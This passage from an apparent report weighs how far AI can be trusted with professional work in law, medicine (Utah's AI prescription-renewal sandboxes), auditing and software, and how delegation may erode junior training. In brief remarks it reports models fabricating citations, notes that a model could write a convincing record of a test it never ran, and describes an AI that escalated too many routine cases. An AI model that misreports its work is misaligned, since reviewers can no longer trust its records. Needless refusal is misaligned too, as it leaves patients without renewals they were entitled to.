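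In this example, better checking is worth more than faster checking. Raising detection from 80% to 90% saves 1.17 hours, so she could spend up to 70 more minutes on the check and still save time overall. Cutting the check from two hours to one would take more time overall if it lowered her detection rate by more than about nine points.

In the same example, if a better model cut the chance of an error from 30% to 10%, the total at 80% detection would fall from 4.89 hours to 3.13. Reviewers may well become less attentive as models improve, but her detection rate would have to drop from 80% to about 35% before the better model left her worse off.

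If the chance of an error fell below about 6%, the two-hour check would take more time than it saved. She might then prefer a shorter check of the riskiest points, but not for a court filing, where she has to verify the authorities however reliable the model is. She should also count losses to other people, since a missed error might take up a few hours of her time but lose her client the case. If she counts only her own hours, she will check too little.

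### Work that is quick to check and work that is not

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal academic at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any time AI saves lawyers creates a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. In terms of the cost test, *v* grows until it uses up the savings. He calls his argument a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

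Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that verification was always part of the job, since lawyers already check junior memos and expert reports. This is partly right, because a litigator who finds a case herself still has to read it, so not all the time she spends reading a model's real cases is extra work. But a commenter on the column answers that established research methods lead to real cases, while a lawyer using AI can waste a long time looking for a case the model made up. Newer models may also give lawyers more to check, since Liu and colleagues found that they cite more cases per document than older models, and less famous ones.

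Yuvaraj's hypothesis seems wrong for work that is quick to check, such as reviewing default judgments with linked evidence, but much more plausible where checking means doing the work again. To check whether a research memo has missed the best precedent, a lawyer has to search for it, which may take as long as the original research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. On such work, *v* is high and *d* is probably low, so a lawyer can spend a long time checking and still miss the error.

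*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists what a lawyer can do when verifying a model's work takes a lot of effort. She can decline the task, do it without the model, or verify everything, even if that means redoing the work. She can also verify what she can and accept the remaining risk, though that may leave her liable. Or she can split the task and give the model only the parts that she can check and on which she has evidence that it is reliable. For the memo on the motion to dismiss, the agent could collect cases and set the relevant passage beside each proposition. She can check that work in minutes, and she would run the search for adverse authority herself.

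## Delegation in medicine, accounting and software

In most law firms, each partner decides when an associate's work needs less checking. Hospitals, audit firms and software teams decide this through more formal routines, which they developed for people long before language models. All three now apply versions of these routines to AI, and they give it very different amounts of freedom.

### How trainee doctors gain independence

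*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* describes how trainee doctors begin by observing, then perform tasks under direct supervision, later under indirect supervision, and eventually on their own. Supervisors also adjust how closely they supervise for each patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student who takes the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervising doctor can sit in, or judge afterwards from the student's account whether he did it well. If the same student were seeing a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, the doctor might stay in the room.

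Many medical training programmes organise decisions about supervision around entrustable professional activities (EPAs), units of work that a supervisor can hand to a trainee, such as taking a patient's history. In *Entrustment as Assessment*, the education researcher Olle ten Cate explains that programmes had struggled to score trainees on broad qualities such as professionalism, and that the scores often did not show whether a trainee could work unsupervised. With an EPA, the supervisor instead decides how closely to watch the trainee on a specific task.

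Several writers want to treat AI the same way. Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose entrustment as a guide to using AI in teaching health professionals. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that a school might trust a model to explain a concept in several ways but not to decide whether a student should advance. For patient care, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sets out three levels of autonomy. At the first, an assistant drafts and a clinician confirms everything. At the second, a cooperative agent plans and carries out steps that a clinician reviews before acting. At the third, an autonomous agent runs the whole process and calls a person only for exceptions. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) adds that a system should move up only as evidence accumulates,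 and never just because it performed acceptably at the level below.

The best feature of this approach is that it attaches trust to a task. A hospital that trusts a model to summarise charts has no reason yet to trust it with doses. But the comparison with trainees is weaker in other respects. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight that protects the quality of care from the supervision of doctors in training, which is also meant to develop them. A supervisor can also step back in whenever a patient worries her, whereas a company usually sets a system's rules once and applies them to everybody. A state that trusts an AI system too soon endangers everyone who uses it, rather than only the patients one student sees.

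### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah was the first American state to approve a programme that lets AI renew prescriptions. A 2024 law allows the state to suspend rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms for Doctronic, a telehealth company.

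To renew a prescription through an AI system in Utah, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system compares the details with a national pharmacy database, then asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, developed new illnesses or allergies, or started other medicines. If it finds no problem, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If something doesn't fit, such as a different dose in the database, it passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list, and it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The fee was $4 at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

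The agreement reduces human review in three phases, much as a hospital does for a trainee.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Nearest equivalent for a trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Direct supervision |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Indirect supervision |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Independent practice with spot checks |

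These numbers are small for deciding whether the AI can renew prescriptions alone. Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 patients' renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). After 1,250 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals. The first phase also averages only 1.3 patients for each drug on the list, so doctors may never review renewals of some drugs before the AI can renew them alone. The agreement counts patients across all drugs together, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Reviewing that many in each class would be a much better test, and closer to the way hospitals trust trainees with one activity at a time.

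### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72, the first doctor would have questioned six or seven of those, and about two would have had neither doctor's support.

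The 97% figure is generous. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If the AI and the first doctor both missed a problem, the case counted as a success. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about signs of bleeding. These were Doctronic's own doctors, and their agreement may partly reflect the automation bias found in the diagnostic trials. The state has since begun an independent review.

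*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical licensing board, gives a fairer comparison. According to the slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Some renewals are matters of judgment, so no reviewer, human or AI, could expect complete agreement.

The AI was often too cautious. It did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and reviewing doctors considered 31% of its clinical escalations unnecessary. In Demir's study, by contrast, models chose a wrong court holding when they should have declined to answer. Doctronic's system has rules that send difficult cases to a doctor, so it relies less on the model to flag its own uncertainty. But the company can relax those rules, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the reviews of the more cautious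 version will be weaker evidence about the new one.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic, using a published scale, rated the worst disagreements between the AI and its reviewers as "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, such as service in several languages and at any hour.

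Seven months after its launch, the Utah programme was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal. The results therefore show how the system performed under supervision and give no direct evidence of how it would perform without it. Press reports nevertheless often describe the system as if it already worked alone. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, for example, uses the word "autonomously". The agreement was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months.

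Accounts of the plans for phase two also differ tenfold in the share of cases to be checked, which matters much more than whether anyone calls the system a tool. Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

### What the doctors objected to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust a dose or notice a new drug interaction, and that patients whose prescriptions renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, the family doctor Alan Smith,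 pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before the launch, and that the state could change or cancel the programme if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. This answered the board's concern about immediate danger but did not settle the more important disagreement over whether the AI should later work without doctors' review.

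Part of that disagreement is about what to compare the AI with. The board described a careful reassessment at each refill. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If a particular practice works that way, a system that always asks about side effects may be an improvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) made a similar comparison when considering whether the AI should need a patient's full health record. It weighed the record's advantages against the information American clinicians routinely use to renew prescriptions. The state's slides list better access to records among the changes it made afterwards or was making.

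Comparing the AI with ordinary practice is fair, but doing so requires data on refills. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded such data before the launch. The company's main study covered 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctors' about 80% of the time. Diagnosing a sore throat has little to do with deciding whether a patient should keep taking a drug she started two years ago.

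National medical opinion is closer to the board's view. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted the position that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). *From Algorithm to Bedside* puts autonomous prescribing in a "red zone" that clinicians should avoid without formal evidence and governance. A director at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI medical services, attributes the opposition mainly to fears about income and jobs. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, but that doesn't weaken Smith's point about blood thinners. The state has since removed at least one drug, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, from the list and formed a working group with the board.

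### Whose name is on the prescription

A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it risks her licence. Utah has largely removed the comparable risk for clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber for these renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. Its licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against them, and not to pursue the company for letting its AI authorise the renewals.

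Patients can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This is fairer than blaming a clinician who had no real control over the decision. But it replaces an individual's fear of discipline with a company's fear of lawsuits, higher premiums and losing its permission to operate. These may be enough to make the company careful about the system as a whole, but they don't give any individual a reason to recheck a particular patient's renewal.

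The Cicero Institute wants to make such arrangements permanent. Its model bill, explained in *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license advanced AI as a "provider" of care rather than treat it as a "device". The company would need insurance equivalent to malpractice cover and would have to tell patients when AI was treating them. The label matters legally because American states license medical professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives already regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine. Some experts think the FDA should now oversee it, but the agency has so far not intervened.

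Utah's slides mention a "digital residency" as one possible long-term model, with federally evaluated training followed by a period of state monitoring. This would apply the junior view unusually literally. A human resident, however, is one person whom supervisors watch for years, and her abilities do not change overnight as an AI system's can after an update.

### From refills to first prescriptions

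In October 2026 Utah approved three more companies and signed agreements with two large health systems. Officials hope AI will help patients who struggle to see a doctor. An executive at Intermountain Health, one of the two systems, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

One of the three, August AI, will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Another, Expect Fitness, will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can prescribe a drug the patient has never taken. The AI scores the severity of a patient's acne from facial photographs and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)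 reports that the AI can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

Doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients and after they are issued for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. These phases are less than half as long as Doctronic's, although choosing a new treatment requires more judgment than renewing an old one. The best explanation is that a bad choice of acne cream does little harm. The licensing board also had a say this time. Nolla met with the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

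Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla can move to the next phase only if reviewing doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug. The separate rule for hard stops is sensible, because an average can hide a few dangerous mistakes. Whether a system reaches 95% depends heavily on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic would fail if the state counted only its first reviewers, who agreed 91% of the time, but would pass with the 97% that includes second opinions.

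In the final phase, reviewers will be slow to find rare errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is seriously wrong, a random 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it, so reviewers would take ten months on average to see their first such error. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner, and Nolla's patients can message a doctor at any time.

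### Working papers and the Deloitte report

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair, and junior staff do most of the detailed testing. A junior might compare a sample of invoices with the ledger, then record in a working paper what she tested, found and concluded. A more senior auditor reviews the paper, and a partner takes responsibility for the whole audit. For companies listed in the United States, the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board make the amount of supervision depend on the risk of a misstatement and on the knowledge and ability of the person doing the work. A second partner from outside the team must also approve the result before the firm issues its opinion.

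These standards suit AI better than the conversations law partners rely on. Working papers have to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and why. A reviewer can therefore follow the work from evidence to conclusion without asking whoever did it, which is useful because a model's account of its own reasoning may be false. The reviewer still has to check some of the invoices, because a model could write a convincing record of a test it never performed.

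Accountants also separate duties so that nobody can both approve an invoice and pay it. Wiles and colleagues' fictional agent, Heath Ledger, works under this rule when it queues payments that only a manager can release. The rule was designed to prevent fraud and error by people, but it works for an agent whether the agent is considered a tool or a junior professional.

Regulators have mostly extended these routines. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, published guidance on AI in audit. The guidance includes an example of a system that picks out unusual accounting entries and advice on what to document. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms had procedures for approving automated tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. In the United States, new rules on technology-assisted analysis cover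 what auditors must do when software examines a whole set of transactions and selects some for investigation. They apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025.

Consulting reports do not have to go through these layers, even when an accounting firm writes them. The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, then noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book, attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. He found other false references, and the report also misquoted a court judgment.

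The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The corrected report removed the false references and the quotation, and disclosed that the team had used a language model, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors, though they look like the citations that language models typically fabricate. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

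The errors resemble those in the legal briefs, but the consequences were milder. No judge questioned the firm, and nobody lost a licence. The department could replace the file on its website, but that would have been little help if it had already cut people's benefits based on an invented source. The false references were discovered only because an outsider knew the literature well enough to doubt one of them. An audit reviewer tracing claims to their evidence would have had a good chance of finding them before publication.

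### Code that a team can take back

Software teams commonly let a new programmer change code from the first week because her changes do not reach customers directly. She works on a separate copy and submits a pull request, a proposal to merge her changes into the shared code. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a colleague reads it. If a fault appears after the merge, the team can often restore the earlier version in minutes. Coding agents fit easily into this system because the tests run the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

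*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. This is encouraging evidence that a team can delegate much more without lowering its standards. However, with twice as many pull requests, the same share means about twice as many reversals. The share also leaves out faults that someone fixed with a later change or that nobody noticed, and some security flaws stay hidden for years.

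More code does not necessarily produce more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A team with both increases would do more than twice as much coding for each release. Review may be one reason for the gap, along with testing and deciding what to build. In terms of the cost test for delegation, AI has greatly reduced the effort of drafting but has not reduced the effort of the later work to the same extent.

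Reverting code also does not undo what the code has already done. The retailer that sent out false refund and cancellation messages could switch its system off, but customers had already received the emails. A team that lets an agent merge code freely may therefore have good reason to require approval before the agent emails customers, deletes data or moves money.

### Four differences between the fields

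How much autonomy AI gets seems to depend on how soon an error becomes apparent, whether anyone can undo it, who it harms, and who must sign off on the work.

| Work | When a serious error usually shows | Whether anyone can undo it | Who is harmed | Who must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court brief | Within weeks, if an opponent or judge checks | Partly, by correcting or withdrawing the brief | The client, the court and the lawyer | A lawyer |
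| Prescription renewal | After hours or months | Often, by stopping the drug, but not after a major bleed | The patient | A licensed prescriber, unless the state waives the rule |
| Company audit | Often after years | The company can restate its accounts, but investors seldom recover all their losses | Investors and lenders | The audit firm |
| Ordinary code change | After minutes or weeks | Usually, by reverting it | Users and the company | Whoever the company chooses |

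Software scores best in every column, and agents have the most freedom there. Audit errors stay hidden longest and mostly hurt people outside the firm, which helps explain why auditors keep several layers of review. The same pattern appears within medicine. Nolla and Doctronic operate in the same state under the same kind of agreement, but the company with the less dangerous drugs has much shorter review phases.

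Whether people call AI a tool or a junior professional is a poor predictor of how much autonomy they give it. McKenna insists that models are tools and not junior engineers, but programmers who agree with him can still let an agent write most of a program, because they can limit the damage by testing the code and undoing changes. The American Medical Association also calls AI a tool, and concludes that it should not act alone.

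The four differences do not explain everything. Doctronic's list included blood thinners from the start, apparently because renewing them is routine, even though an error with those drugs can kill. Shortages also matter, because a state where patients wait months for a doctor will accept risks that it would refuse if appointments were easy to get. The rule on who must sign differs from the other three because a legislature can change it without making the work any safer. The label can matter here, because calling an AI system a "provider" might let a state license it and remove the need for a human prescriber.

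This explanation also comes from a few cases, and nobody has measured autonomy the same way across the professions. It would be more convincing if it predicted what happens next, such as whether Utah keeps requiring human approval for blood thinners longer than for allergy tablets.

Tasks within one profession can differ as much as the professions do. The litigator can throw away a research memo, so it is rather like code on a separate copy, but a brief that an agent has already filed is more like the retailer's emails.

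## Training the people who will supervise

The litigator can safely delegate a research memo because she can tell a good one from a bad one. She probably learned to do that as an associate, by writing memos that partners marked up. If her firm now gives those memos to a model, its associates will get less of this practice. Some of those associates will be partners supervising models in ten years, and they could lack the skill to judge the models' work.

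### How lawyers acquire judgment

*The training crisis* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026), an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, distinguishes skill at working with AI from legal judgment. People learn both only through practice, but a lawyer can become good at working with AI in months, while legal judgment takes years. The essay illustrates how judgment develops with a first-year associate who spends weeks reviewing thousands of documents for a deal. She learns what a normal clause looks like, so later she will notice an abnormal one. A partner with 25 years of such experience can therefore catch up on AI faster than a junior who is fluent with AI can acquire the partner's judgment.

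Cline's *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* describes three kinds of practice that AI can take away. The first is drafting. An associate who writes forty motions to dismiss has to organise each argument, commit to a position and see what a partner crosses out, and Cline argues that reading forty good motions would not teach her the same things. The second is research. An associate who works through the cases on whether a court has jurisdiction over an out-of-state company learns how the leading decisions relate and where the courts disagree. A tool that returns the three best cases answers her question without teaching her this. The third is calibration, or learning how far to trust her own predictions, which lawyers do partly by losing motions they expected to win. A model's tidy analysis may hide how uncertain the law is.

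Cline calls the result a "bootstrapping problem". A junior who starts out reviewing a model's drafts needs the judgment that writing drafts would have given her. Choi and colleagues found that AI helped the weakest students most, so her work may look adequate to her firm until she has to manage without the model or train somebody else. Roberts and Wilkins add that errors become subtler as models improve, so reviewers need more judgment while fewer of them are acquiring it.

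Cline relies on general research about expertise, and neither essay measures lawyers. Writing memos plausibly teaches people to check them, but it may not be the only way to learn, or even a very good one.

### Who pays for the training

A law firm needs trained lawyers but can hire them from other firms. Roberts and Wilkins think this makes the problem worse, because each firm can sensibly automate its junior work and expect to recruit experienced lawyers later. If every firm does this, there will be no experienced lawyers left to recruit.

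*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which each person is first a novice and then an expert. Novices provide labour, and in exchange they work beside experts and pick up knowledge that nobody can fully write down. Automation that lets experts work without novices can disrupt this exchange even while it raises output. Law firms rely on a similar arrangement. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, the law professor Nik Guggenberger points out that junior work has always both earned fees and trained lawyers. A client who pays an associate to review documents also pays for her education. If a model reviews them, the firm has to fund that education itself, and a rival may hire her as soon as she becomes useful.

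The largest American law firms have begun to hire fewer graduates. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports figures from NALP, an association that tracks legal hiring. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates of that class, about 540 (7.5%) fewer than the year before. This was the first fall since 2014. Summer programmes, through which large firms recruit, shrank from an average of ten students per office in 2023 to eight in 2025 (NALP, 2026).

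Law firms hired more lawyers from each other in 2025. NALP's *U.S. Law Firm Lateral Hiring Shows Broad Growth in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 16%, split about evenly between partners and associates. FindLaw reports that 141 American and Canadian firms hired 3,296 experienced lawyers and 3,039 entry-level associates in 2025. Most firms in a survey by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting planned to favour experienced associates over new ones through 2027, according to Above the Law.

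Roberts and Wilkins would expect this pattern, but AI probably explains little of it so far. The graduating class also shrank by 7.0%, so the share of graduates who went to the largest firms stayed at about 18%. Those firms chose most of their 2025 recruits about two years earlier, well before they had agents that could take on whole assignments. The ABA Journal attributes the smaller summer programmes to overhiring during the pandemic and an uncertain economy. Gray leaves open whether the fall is a temporary correction or a lasting change driven partly by generative AI. Hiring from the classes of 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence, because firms will have chosen those graduates with today's models in mind.

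### Experiments on learning with AI

Researchers have tested what people can do without AI after working with it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects many of these experiments. The table gives some of its examples and adds a trial with law students.

| People and task | AI help | Later result without AI, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school students, mathematics | GPT-4 that gave solutions | 17% lower exam scores |
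| The same trial | GPT-4 that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Software engineers, an unfamiliar code library | A coding assistant | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| 120 people studying | An unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 211 undergraduates, a technical topic | Any chatbot | 6.7 points higher at once, 5.1 points higher a week later |
| About 100 law students, an unfamiliar legal rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo | A better second memo |

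The trial with software engineers comes closest to testing Cline's worry. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that AI impaired the engineers' understanding of code and their ability to read and debug it. According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on debugging questions, and supervisors need that skill to find out why a model's code fails. The engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster. But the quiz came straight after the task, so it measures what people learned in one session, not the effect of years of such work.

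How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. The engineers who asked only for explanations of concepts, never for code, scored between 65% and 86% and finished as quickly as those who delegated everything, according to *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026). In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and those who had AI could type "answer?" to get a solution. Once they had to work alone, they did worse and gave up sooner than the others. Fan notes that across all the paper's experiments, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

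Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite overall result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a subject such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. A week later, those who had used it mainly for explanations had kept their gains, while those who had it draft text had lost the improvement in their essays.

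Most of these trials are weak evidence that juniors should ask AI for explanations and never for drafts, because participants chose how to use it and keener learners may have preferred explanations. The mathematics trial is better evidence because the researchers decided at random who got solutions and who got hints.

### The law students who did better

The Minnesota trial by Schwarcz and three colleagues is the most relevant to law. Students wrote a first memo with or without Gemini, then all answered questions and applied the rule to a new client's problem without AI. The researchers had predicted that students who had used Gemini would do worse at this stage, but they did better. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that their first memos had also been 50% to 70% better.

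In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the later advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped students understand the law and that they retained this understanding. According to Midwest Frontier AI, however, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the advantage might instead have come from the better notes of those who had used Gemini. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because students answered them without any materials. AI use did not reduce comprehension on those questions, which is still evidence against the prediction.

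A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages and that these students took 69 minutes on average. An average that close to the limit could also mean that many of them were short of time. Schwarcz accepted that some would have done better with more time, but pointed out that lawyers also work to deadlines.

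The students also had instructions to check Gemini's summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions, which a hurried associate may not do. They were second- or third-year law students, so they had already learned to read cases. Schwarcz still bans AI for his first-year students because nobody has data on its long-term effect on skills.

The longest study so far of AI's effect on learning comes from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose after they adopted AI while their closed-book exam scores fell. The students chose whether to adopt it, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

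### Doctors who lose the AI

People who already have a skill might also lose it. In a 2025 Polish study, 19 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* compares their examinations without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

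A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
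| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate change. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise.

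Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Neither study provides much evidence about a junior who never does the work, because all these doctors still examined every patient themselves. An associate who receives a finished memo from a model loses far more practice than these doctors did.

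### Other ways to train a junior

The old apprenticeship is also unproven. Wilkins often points out that nobody has shown that associates reading documents in a warehouse at 3 a.m. learn efficiently to recognise privileged material. He and Roberts also admit that busy partners may not teach well or share the best opportunities fairly. If part of a junior's document review taught her nothing, a firm could automate that part without harming her training, but it would first have to identify it.

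Martin argues in *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers* that the fear of lost training is a "category error" that confuses today's junior tasks with the purpose of having juniors. Juniors once copied cases out of books and later searched databases, and the profession kept producing partners. Martin expects juniors to move into jobs such as managing a firm's AI policies or updating its clause library. However, juniors who searched databases still had to read the cases and write the memo, and a model can now do both. Martin also warns that some firms will remove the work that taught judgment without replacing it.

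Gary Wingens, chair of the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, is more optimistic. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026), he predicts that clients will buy more legal work as it gets cheaper, and describes a project that went ahead after AI cut its expected cost by about 70%. If all prices fell that far, clients would have to buy more than three times as much work to keep the firm's revenue level. Wingens also says AI can help juniors learn by explaining unfamiliar provisions, which is consistent with the better results in the learning trials. He says this depends on juniors continuing to question the output and supervisors taking time to teach.

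Juniors could also learn by checking a model's work. LLRX's *Before Judgment*, written by a recent graduate, proposes that law students practise finding subtle mistakes in polished answers and tracing claims to their sources. The writer concedes that repeated review might sharpen judgment faster than traditional training did, but doubts that a beginner can supervise well on her first day. One first-year lawyer told the writer that AI lets him produce work "above my class year", but he worries that he can't tell whether the analysis is sound.

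Whether juniors learn from reviewing work probably depends on feedback. A junior who approves a memo with a hidden mistake learns nothing from it unless someone shows her the mistake. Firms could plant errors in memos to keep reviewers alert, and a partner could also go through the errors the junior missed with her. Simulated negotiations could give her more practice than real clients provide. Roberts and Wilkins doubt that exercises can replace work with real consequences, and note that pilots train in simulators but must still serve as co-pilots before they take command.

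Aviation also offers a model for regulators. Cline cites research in which how well airline pilots flew by hand depended on how recently they had practised, not on their total hours, and American guidance encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. Lawyers' ethics rules require competence and supervision but assume that firms will keep producing competent lawyers. A bar could ask firms to show that each new associate researches and drafts some work unaided every year. This would cost a firm money, but less than having too few people in 2036 who can review a brief.

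### Whether the tool view avoids the problem

A firm that sees AI as a tool is more likely to keep associates in charge of assignments, whereas a partner who prefers a model to another junior may not hire the associate. The tool view therefore preserves some opportunities to learn, but associates may not use them. An associate can have a model draft the whole memo, then check it and sign it as her own. Most participants in the learning trials used AI as a tool for their own work, and some of them learned less.

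Most of the junior programmers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) likewise said that learning with AI was shallower than learning from documentation and trial and error. One felt they would "never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, and asked them only about matters such as business rules and design. This saves the seniors time, but gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

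Associates might learn more if they outlined a memo and found the main cases themselves before asking a model for a competing draft, then explained the differences to a partner. A firm could do this whether it treats AI as a supervised tool or as a junior professional. It would lose much of the time the model saves on that memo, so it might reserve the exercise for a few assignments a month.

### What data would settle it

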